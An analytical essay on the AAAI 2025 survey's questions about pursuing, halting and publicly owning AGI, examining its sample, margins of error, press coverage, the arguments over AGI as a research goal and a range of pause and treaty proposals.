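# The AAAI 2025 survey questions on pursuing, halting and owning artificial general intelligence

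## The survey, its respondents and how its results were reported

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research, along with the results of a survey that 475 people answered. Three of the questions were about what should happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the respondents, 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI, 70% opposed halting AGI research until people can fully control the resulting systems, and 82% wanted AGI developed by private entities to be publicly owned.

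Most respondents would not make AGI the goal, but most would not stop the work on it either. An even larger majority would not leave AGI privately owned once it was built. This combination of views does not fit any of the familiar camps. How much can be concluded from the percentages depends on who answered and what AAAI asked them, and much of the press coverage was careless about both.

### The panel and its report

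Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM and AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, led the project. According to her introduction to AAAI (2025), she chose 24 experienced AI researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online, with monthly calls and one full-day meeting in January. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Rodney Brooks of MIT and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Fifteen more people each helped with one chapter. Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal institute Mila, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research helped with the chapter on AGI. Rossi announced the result at AAAI's 2025 conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

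AGI is one of 17 topics, which also include reasoning, hardware, sustainability and the role of universities. Each topic has its own chapter, in which panel members outline its history, current state and open problems. Each chapter ends with a section headed "Community Opinion", which summarizes the survey responses on that topic. The 77%, 70% and 82% figures come from the community survey, not from a vote by the panel.

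Members of the panel later began a series of filmed discussions of the report, starting with the chapter on AGI. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists the speakers as Russell, Horvitz and Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at Aachen and Leiden, with Rossi as moderator.

### What respondents may have understood by AGI

The definition above is based on performance. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) used it in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* to describe what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic say they are trying to build. Journalists who covered the AAAI survey defined AGI slightly differently. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* describes it as a machine that takes in information and learns from it as a human would. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level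 intelligence, scientists agree* also uses learning as the criterion.

A system that does most office work at a professional's level but cannot learn a new trade on the job might well count as AGI under the first definition, but it would not under the second. Such a system is plausible, since The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the inability to learn continuously among the shortcomings that the panel found in AI at the time.

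The same article notes that the field has neither a formal definition of AGI nor agreed criteria for testing it. ARC-AGI, a test made up of coloured-grid puzzles, does little to settle the matter. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Recht: "There's nothing about ARC that's general." Rossi is wary of the term herself. "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI," she told Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, an article published by her employer, IBM. She added that if the word implies replacing people, "AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it."

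This matters for all three questions. Two respondents could both oppose a halt, or both favour public ownership, but agree on little else because one pictures a very capable assistant and the other pictures a machine that outthinks governments.

### The questions

AAAI also asked how likely scaling is to produce AGI, and this fourth question got most of the attention. Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models, and it had been the leading companies' main approach for several years.

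Most readers got the figures second-hand. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes AAAI's own sentences for the goal question and the scaling question. The table's percentages for the other two questions come from The Decoder. The trade site RTInsights also described the halt question, without figures, in *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025). The table's second column paraphrases each question, except where there are quotation marks.

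| Question | What it asked | Form of the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal question | Which comes first: AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", or the direct pursuit of AGI | A choice between the two | 77% to 23% (O’Donovan and colleagues) |
| Halt question | Whether research aimed at AGI should stop until people can fully control such systems | One figure, the share opposed | 70% opposed (The Decoder) |
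| Ownership question | Whether AGI that private entities develop should be publicly owned | One figure, the share in favour | 82% in favour (The Decoder) |
| Scaling question | Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" will produce AGI | A scale that included "unlikely" and "very unlikely" | 76% chose one of those two (O’Donovan and colleagues) |

The two shares on the goal question add up to 100%, so anyone who wanted both things equally had to choose one or go uncounted. On the halt question, RTInsights described the 70% majority as people who either do not support a halt or believe that nobody could enforce one. If that is accurate, the 70% may include some who would welcome a halt if it could be enforced, and the figure does not separate them from people who think a halt would be a mistake.

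### Who answered

Rossi wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", and AAAI's office staff prepared and sent out the survey. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students. Most respondents (67%) were affiliated mainly with academia, and 19% with corporate research. The respondents were mostly from North America (53%), Asia (20%) and Europe (19%).

A largely academic sample is normal for surveys of AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 usable responses from researchers who had published AI papers, and 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. But only 25% of those who reported where they worked named the United States, and 17% of the whole sample worked in low- and middle-income countries, so AAAI's respondents lean towards North America more than is usual in the field. AAAI's 90 or so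 corporate researchers also provide only limited evidence of what people inside AI companies think. Most of the respondents who favoured public ownership of privately developed AGI did not work for the companies that would have to hand it over.

The 475 respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. AAAI gives the share who answered for two themes, which was slightly over 55% for reasoning and 31% for embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment). For two more themes, the number of respondents can be worked out from the decimals in the reported percentages. In the chapter on AI agents, 68.86%, 54.49% and 41.32% of respondents picked various uses for them, which match 115, 91 and 69 people out of 167. In the chapter on ethics and safety, the figures of 58.75%, 71.88% and 55.63% match 94, 115 and 89 people out of 160. So about a third of the 475 answered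 the questions on each of these two themes.

Neither The Decoder nor Gizmodo reports how many people answered the AGI questions. Gizmodo wrote of "76% of 475 respondents", which would be right only if everybody had answered, and that did not happen on any of the four themes above. AGI was much in the news and may well have drawn more respondents than agents did, but this is a guess. If the number of respondents was between those for embodied AI and reasoning, 147 to 261 people answered, and the 70% who opposed a halt were 103 to 183 people. If all 475 had answered, that 70% would have been about 330 people.

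Leaving out how many people answered a question can make a finding look much broader than it is. Of the participants who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on the older AI methods that work with explicit rules and logic. The Decoder reported this as "over 60 percent of researchers", but it was about 161 people, a third of the 475 participants.

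### Sampling error, and the larger problem of self-selection

The usual way to say how far a survey result might be off is the margin of error. For a share *p* and a number of answers *n*, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the share in the whole population. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a range wide enough to catch the true share in about 95 samples out of 100. For the halt question *p* is 0.70, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21. Divide by 475, take the root, multiply by 1.96, and the margin is 0.041, or about 4 points. With fewer answers it grows:

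| If this many answered | Same turnout as | Margin on a 70% result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | the whole survey | 4.1 points | 66% to 74% |
| 261 | reasoning | 5.6 points | 64% to 76% |
| 167 | AI agents | 7.0 points | 63% to 77% |
| 147 | embodied AI | 7.4 points | 63% to 77% |

Even in the bottom row, a clear majority is against a halt, so sampling error alone gives little reason for concern.

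But the formula contains only the share and the number of answers, and it assumes that chance alone decided who ended up in the sample. Here, respondents chose whether to fill in the survey and then whether to answer on a given theme. The calculation above does not measure this self-selection.

A hypothetical example shows how much unequal response rates can skew a result. Suppose 10,000 researchers are evenly split on a halt, and 9.8% of the 5,000 opponents answer the survey but only 4.2% of the 5,000 supporters do. The survey would get 490 answers against a halt and 210 for one, so it would report 70% opposed. The overall response rate of 7% is realistic. O’Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 authors, and 7.6% of them started the questionnaire. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rates would shrink the margin of error to about one point, but the result would still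 be 70%.

In that example, opponents are 2.3 times as likely to answer as supporters. This is a large gap, but two filters in a row could produce it with a ratio of only about 1.5 at each step. An even split would become 77% only if one side were 3.3 times as likely to answer as the other, and 82% only if it were 4.6 times as likely. So of the three majorities, the one for public ownership is the hardest to attribute to response bias, and the one against a halt is the easiest. The bias could also have lowered the reported opposition to a halt, which would be higher than 70% in the wider AAAI community if people who fear AGI were more likely to answer.

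Some evidence suggests that respondents chose the themes closest to their own work. Of those who answered on reasoning, 79% called the topic relevant to their research. Of those who answered on embodied AI, 74% called it at least somewhat relevant, and 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, which is roughly what one would expect from people who work on it. The embodied AI chapter, chaired by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, includes a warning that respondents selected themselves and that readers should bear the bias in mind. Other chapters are worded less carefully. The factuality chapter states that "Over 75% of the AAAI community" called the topic relevant to their research, but the figure covers only those who answered the survey.

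### What the press made of it

Most reporters who covered AGI chose one number from the report's 17 chapters, the 76% of surveyed researchers who doubted that scaling would achieve it. That number was an obvious contrast to AI companies' forecasts that AGI may arrive soon. In a story that Fortune (2025) carried on 28 March, the news agency AFP quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI on AGI "coming into view" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on its possible arrival in 2026. AFP pointed out that such forecasts help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy.

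When news outlets reworded the survey's result on scaling, nearly every change made it firmer or broader than the respondents' answers. In the survey, 76% of respondents judged it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025), on the technology site eWeek, said that 76% of AI researchers considered AGI itself an "unrealistic goal". But a researcher can doubt that larger models will lead to AGI and still expect another method to succeed, and many of the respondents who wanted symbolic methods included may have thought so. Live Science replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are only one of the current approaches. It also called the respondents "industry experts", although two-thirds of them were academics.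 Gizmodo changed "unlikely" to a statement that scaling will not be sufficient, and merged the panel with the survey into "a panel of hundreds". AFP presented the result as the view of most academics in the field.

The three questions about what should be done got much less coverage. The Decoder reported the halt and ownership results with their percentages, in a single sentence, and left out the goal question. RTInsights covered the goal and halt questions without giving figures, and was inconsistent about the first. Early in the article it calls the people who put acceptable risk ahead of AGI "a not insignificant group", and only near the end does it say they were most of the respondents. Gizmodo gave none of the three results but quoted the AGI chapter's overall verdict that the answers show "a cautious yet forward-moving approach". The survey had drawn little attention even on a forum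 whose readers argue about AGI every day. In a short post there, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, van der Weij repeated the 76% and 77% figures and remarked that he had not seen the report posted anywhere.

Few outlets covered these questions, so the wording each one used matters more. The Decoder reported that 70% of respondents oppose a pause "until safety mechanisms are in place", while RTInsights described a halt until there are methods for "fully controlling these systems". RTInsights' condition is far harder to meet. A company could point to safety mechanisms today, such as filters and tests before release, but nobody has demonstrated full control of a system more capable than its makers, and some researchers think it is impossible. A respondent might accept a pause until safety mechanisms are in place but reject one that requires full control, because it could last forever.

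The Decoder misreported the ownership question. It wrote that 82% believe AGI from private companies should be "publicly controlled", but the question was about public ownership. Governments can control things they do not own, for example by licensing nuclear power stations, grounding aircraft or taking drugs off the market. A respondent who wanted AGI supervised in this way could agree that it should be publicly controlled without wanting the state to own it.

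## Whether AGI should be the goal of AI research

The 77% majority for acceptable risk on the goal question looks like a vote against AGI, and for some respondents it probably was. Others may have wanted AGI very much and still given the majority's answer, because an argument over AGI as a goal can be about any of four claims:

- AGI is possible.
- AGI is desirable, in that the world would be better off with it.
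- AGI should be the organizing goal of AI research, the aim by which researchers and funders judge what is worth doing.
- Researchers should pursue AGI directly, by trying to build it now.

A person can accept any of these and reject the next. Possibility is probably the least disputed. Mackworth's chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's report mentions no intrinsic obstacle so far to building agents that match or outperform people, and 51% of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed call AGI inevitable. But someone can think AGI is inevitable without welcoming it. Someone who would welcome it may expect it to arrive as a by-product of other work, and so see no need for the field to organize around it. And a researcher who regards AGI as the field's long-term aim might spend a career on memory or causal reasoning, two of the weaknesses that The Decoder lists from the report, without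 trying to build the complete system.

AAAI's phrase "the direct pursuit of AGI" fits only the last claim, so a respondent could accept the other three and still side with the 77%.

### Researchers who want both

The two options were also different in kind. An acceptable balance of risk and benefit is a condition that any AI system might meet or fail, while AGI is a type of system. If someone asked aircraft engineers whether they prioritize acceptable safety over supersonic flight, nearly all would choose safety, including those who design supersonic aircraft.

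A researcher who wants AGI, but only at acceptable risk, could answer differently depending on how they read "prioritize". In optimization terms, progress towards AGI is this researcher's objective and the risk limit is a constraint. If "prioritize" means choosing which to keep when they can't have both, the researcher chooses acceptable risk. If it means choosing what to work towards, the researcher might well choose AGI.

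Any number of the 77% could want AGI. If everyone in the 23% wants it, the share of all respondents who do is somewhere between 23% and 100%, which is too wide a range to be useful. The split is stronger evidence that few of these respondents would pursue AGI first and consider the risks afterwards. Even some of the 23% may have chosen AGI because they thought its benefits would easily outweigh its risks.

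Many researchers see both high risks and high benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao and colleagues classed 40.9% as ambivalent in this sense. Answers to AAAI's own questions on reasoning also suggest that the forced choice hid some agreement. Respondents to those questions could endorse two aims at once, and 88.6% rated a focus on human-level reasoning as valuable or essential, while 92.4% said the same of a focus on reasoning within particular domains. If the same people answered both questions, at least 81% endorsed both aims. Human-level reasoning is not the whole of AGI, but these answers are hard to reconcile with a widespread view that AI should stay narrow.

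It is also unclear which risks the respondents had in mind. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their single biggest worry about AI, 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and only 3% existential risk. Respondents worried about any of these would have had reason to put acceptable risk first.

### The case against AGI as the field's goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a fuller argument than any survey answer. It describes six "traps" that make it harder for a field to choose good goals. The 16 authors, some of whom work at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, think all six already existed and that talk of AGI makes them worse.

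Three of the traps come from vagueness. In the "Illusion of Consensus", people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. "Generality Debt" builds up when researchers promise a general system but put off deciding what it should be good at. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs and its performance on kinds of data it has not seen, and notes that most papers never specify which meaning they use. "Supercharging Bad Science" is the effect of this vagueness on research. If a team has not said what would count as progress towards AGI, it can count almost any result as progress and treat a finding it stumbled on as confirmation of a theory.

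The other traps concern who chooses the goal, and why. "Presuming Value-Neutrality" means defining intelligence as if it were a purely technical matter, even though any definition ranks some abilities above others. In a "Goal Lottery", money or luck determines the goal. The paper's example is OpenAI's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The paper also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on another threshold, systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. "Normalized Exclusion" leaves out the people whom the technology will affect, the disciplines that study them, and universities that cannot afford the computing power.

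Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI research pursue many highly specific goals at once, and that a wider range of people set them. In practice, this would mean spreading computing power across many lines of research, when most of it might otherwise go to AGI.

Their complaint about vagueness is hard to answer, and it applies to AAAI's own survey. Their claim that AGI makes the other problems worse is less well supported. They argue from examples and do not compare work aimed at AGI with other AI research, and researchers chased benchmark scores and overstated results long before AGI was fashionable. They are fair to the opposing view, which is that the field should keep the goal and define it better. They credit Morris and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, and admit that they cannot rule out that such efforts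 will succeed. They reply that people mostly want AGI as a goal because it offers one unifying vision, that no definition can reconcile such a vision with having many goals, and that words like "intelligence" will continue to attract hype.

They say that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This is an awkward conclusion for them, because people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as about what intelligence is. They do point to established ways of testing whether a product meets its users' needs, but those methods work on particular products and would not help a funding agency choose between robotics and theorem proving.

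Rossi's view that AI should augment people is an objection to using AGI to replace them, not to making machines more capable. She told Brodsky about an IBM project to make AI more reliable by having a symbolic component check whether a language model's answer makes logical sense. But the same program can augment people or replace them. If software can draft any contract as well as a lawyer, an employer can use it to lighten the lawyer's workload or to eliminate the job. Still, AI that matched people at everything would remove an employer's main reason for keeping them, so someone who shares Rossi's view has good reason to pursue a different research goal.

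### The case for it

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the goal of AGI to the 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and others for the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, researchers then promised too much, the field went through several "winters", and many people in machine learning avoided the term "artificial intelligence" altogether. Their caution was a response to embarrassment, so a defender of AGI can fairly say that it was never an argument against the original aim.

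OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since taken up that aim. OpenAI's founding statement of 2015, which the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* quotes in order to criticize it, based its case on the stakes, saying that both the good and the damage human-level AI could do are hard to fathom. Defenders can add that the goal has produced results, since companies that organized themselves around AGI built many of the most capable systems. That counts in favour of a unifying goal, but the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of work at Google on machine translation, the sort of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more of.

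The expected benefits are the best reason to want AGI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, sped up one part of biology, and the respondents' interest in such specialized tools is easy to understand. But each one takes years of expert work on a single problem. A general system could do similar work in many fields, including those too small or poorly funded to get their own specialized tools. There is already some sign of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI offers the same model for office work and software engineering. If generality works like this, AGI need not compete with more specific goals, because it would make most of them easier to reach.

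By the same reasoning, AGI would multiply the harm if something goes wrong, and the companies acknowledge this in writing. Google DeepMind (2025) argues that AGI could transform the world and that even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes "massive risks" and proposes releasing less powerful versions first, so that people can learn from each. Someone who agrees with both documents could work at either company and still answer the goal question with the majority. No mission statement can establish whether the companies would give up AGI to keep the risk acceptable.

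### Whether doubts about scaling explain the answer

Some respondents may have ranked AGI low simply because they thought it was far off, since 76% doubted that scaling would produce it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% gave both majority answers.

One opinion did not necessarily cause the other. A researcher who thinks that larger models will fall short could conclude that AGI is a poor goal, or that the field should work on it more directly by looking for whatever is missing. Many respondents thought symbolic methods were missing, and RTInsights reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. Stuart Russell complained to New Scientist, in a remark repeated in TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, that companies had invested vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what was going on.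 A researcher who takes AGI entirely seriously could still make this criticism of the method.

AI has improved a lot since the survey. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the ARC series, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

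The software around the model accounts for a good part of such scores. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% on a setup that preserved its internal reasoning between steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI had declared the "AGI era" based on the higher score. That score is fair, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But the model was the same size in both runs, so scaling cannot explain the 37-point difference.

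Training has also changed. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and to bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Until about 2024, most people used "scaling" to mean pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies now spend heavily on this as well, so it is also scaling in a sense. Whether the 76% have turned out wrong therefore depends partly on what they counted as "current AI approaches". Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning already existed, and AAAI's chapter on reasoning cites DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025. Respondents who counted these models as current should be less confident today, but those who were thinking only of larger pre-trained models can say that the progress needed something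 more.

The ARC-AGI-3 games also give some support to those who expected symbolic methods to matter. GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning its moves. It used symbols, as most respondents on reasoning had predicted, but a neural network produced them without engineers building in a separate logical system.

ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI, even though the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and clear endings. The research group Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and short research articles. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra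 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra still at 65%. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempts. A weak junior colleague has similar habits, but the best score rose 17 points within weeks, which suggests that these habits may not last.

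Forecast dates for AGI have moved closer, though forecasters define it differently. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that it has arrived. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick defines AGI as a system as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis, whose definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

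Even the latest of these dates is close enough that any of the 77% who passed over AGI because they thought it was remote would have to reconsider. Respondents who were instead worried about its dangers now have less time to find out whether the risk can be made acceptable.

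## Whether AGI research should stop until the systems can be controlled

A halt would give them that time, yet 70% of respondents opposed one. The proposed halt was severe, and the question did not specify who would enforce it.

### What the question asked people to accept

Most pause proposals cover the training of very large models. AAAI asked about research, which is much broader and harder to police. A large training run needs a data centre that inspectors can find, but a few people may be able to develop a new learning algorithm without one. Whether research is "aimed at AGI" also depends on what the researchers intend. Two teams could write the same code to give a chatbot a better memory, one to improve customer service and the other as a step towards AGI, and only the second team would have to stop.

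A halt to research could affect university departments, where most of AAAI's respondents worked, while a limit on huge training runs would affect a few companies. Some respondents may therefore have been defending their own jobs.

Still, a halt that covered only large training runs could stop working as research advanced, which is a serious reason to include research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed plan for a halt by treaty, points out that more efficient algorithms could make up for restrictions on hardware, and that other approaches to AI would probably need far less computing power than today's.

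Full control, the condition for ending the halt, is just as demanding. Russell (2023), who had already worked on the problem of control for a decade, described it to a US Senate subcommittee as how people can keep power "forever" over entities that will eventually be more powerful than humans. No one can test full control of AGI before AGI exists, so the evidence would have to come from theory or from weaker systems.

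### Whether the majority rejected the aim or only its feasibility

Neither RTInsights nor The Decoder lists the answer options. Of the two, only RTInsights mentioned doubts about enforcement. If respondents could only agree or disagree, that remark is RTInsights' own interpretation, but the remark is specific enough that "unenforceable" may well have been one of the options.

The result would mean something different if even two in seven opponents objected only because they thought a halt unenforceable. They would account for 20 of the 70 percentage points, so only half of all respondents would have rejected the halt itself. Some of the 30% who did not oppose a halt may have been undecided rather than supportive.

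Some people hold the mixed view. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A researcher who felt the same way about a halt could have been among the 70% who opposed one in the AAAI survey. Graded answers would at least have separated firm opponents from doubtful ones. GovAI's *New Survey*, on safety practices for companies building AGI, let experts grade their agreement or answer "I don't know".

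### Actual proposals for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called for new regulators, audits and public money for safety research. Stuart Russell, who later joined AAAI's panel, and Yoshua Bengio, who helped with the panel's AGI chapter, both signed it.

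AAAI's leaders answered in 2023 with a letter of their own, which AAAI published. The 19 signatories were its president, president-elect and former presidents. They wanted governments to "insightfully regulate applications" and to give scientists enough resources for research on large-scale models, but they did not ask for a pause. Eight of them, including Francesca Rossi and Eric Horvitz, later sat on the 2025 panel. The panel therefore had prominent people on both sides, and most respondents took a position close to the one the society's leaders had taken two years earlier.

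Later proposals mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, called for a prohibition until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the statement but wrongly describes it as a call to suspend AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* goes further than the statement, supporting a pause on frontier experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence.

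The treaty plan described above, also presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), would stop both dangerous training runs and research aimed at superintelligence. According to the plan, a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a much looser proposal in November 2026. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

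| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI's halt question, March 2025 | Research aimed at AGI | No fixed term | Full control of such systems | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the agreed period | The labs, or governments if the labs do not act |
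| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support | Not stated |
| Treaty plan presented at IASEAI 2026 | Dangerous training runs, and research aimed at superintelligence | No fixed term, probably long | The ability to develop superintelligence safely | Governments, worldwide |
| OpenAI leaders' limits, November 2026 | Development beyond an agreed level of superhuman ability | Until the labs meet the condition | Adequate safeguards at each limit | The labs, by agreement |

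Someone could oppose the halt described in the AAAI survey and still support the 2023 letter, because the pause it called for was temporary and left most research alone. They could also support OpenAI's limits, which apply only above human ability. A lab could build a system that matches people at everything without reaching those limits.

The Statement on Superintelligence would also allow some AGI development, though perhaps not much. If AGI can do AI research, superintelligence might soon follow, so a government trying to prevent it would have to intervene early. A researcher who opposed AAAI's halt because it had no enforcer could accept the treaty plan, which has one, but a researcher who thinks governments should never forbid a line of research would still have to reject it.

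*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, addresses the problem of enforcement. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, because competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a pause. Anyone who answered AAAI's question by calling a halt unenforceable would have good reason to sign the statement.

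### The arguments for and against a halt

Many opponents of a halt argue that researchers cannot learn to control advanced AI without building it. OpenAI's plan to release weaker systems first and learn from each one rests on this idea. One reply is that existing models already give safety researchers plenty to study. This is a good defense of a limit on training, which would leave those models available. It is less convincing as a defense of the halt on research that AAAI asked about, because work on control is often work on capability too. Researchers interested in safety helped develop training from human feedback, which turned language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A strict halt to research aimed at AGI might well have prohibited that work.

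The more common objection in politics is that rivals would continue. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

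*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A small model, not taken from that paper, shows when this could work. Suppose that winning the race is worth *W* to a country, that losing control of the technology would cost it *L*, and that the chance of losing control is *p*. If nobody else is building, a country that builds can expect

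(1 − *p*)*W* − *pL*.

This is negative when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *W*/*L*. If losing control would be 20 times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is a risk of just under 5%. A government that put the risk at 10% would do better not to build, provided that its rivals also held back. But if a rival is building, the country faces much of the danger whatever it does, so it may as well try to win.

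The same government could therefore sincerely want a halt and still race. To stop, it would need proof that the others had stopped, which is why so much of the debate is about verification. It would also have to believe that the risk is high enough to justify stopping. The treaty plan acknowledges that neither the United States nor China is currently worried enough to agree to a halt.

Another argument against a halt is that AGI is too remote to justify one. Field (2025) put a version of this to 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". If they were right, a halt would have been premature and would have delayed useful by-products for decades. This argument has weakened the most, because AI has progressed since the survey and forecasters now expect AGI soon.

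Supporters of a halt mostly argue that if people lose control of a system more capable than they are, they may not get a second chance. Nobody knows in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the treaty plan would stop development well short of the danger. Opponents can answer that delay also does permanent harm, because people will die of diseases that AGI might have helped to cure. The online essay Keep the Future Human disputes how much would be lost, arguing that AI tools can provide almost everything people want without AGI.

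The risk of irreversible harm is a strong reason to pause AGI research until researchers meet an achievable condition. It is a weaker reason to wait for complete control, because if nobody can achieve it, the benefits of AGI would be permanently lost too.

### What other surveys of researchers found

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI provides the best evidence on whether researchers dislike the aim of a slowdown or only doubt that it would work. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry about rivals pulling ahead. Even so, only about 35% preferred slower progress, including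 5% who chose "much slower". About 27% preferred the current speed and 38% something faster.

So in 2023 most researchers probably did not want a general slowdown even if everyone took part, which makes it less likely that the 70% in the AAAI survey were mainly concerned about enforcement. But the 2023 result was about AI in general, and a researcher could want faster progress in medical AI and still want work on AGI to wait for better methods of control.

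O'Donovan and colleagues asked in 2024 whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to agree. Only 24% disagreed that AGI is inevitable, but Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that this question included no timeline, so even someone who expected AGI in 200 years could agree that it is inevitable.

About 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment (getting AI to act on human values and intentions) as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. In the whole sample, only 1.6% worried most about the speed of development, and 1.0% worried most that progress might stall.

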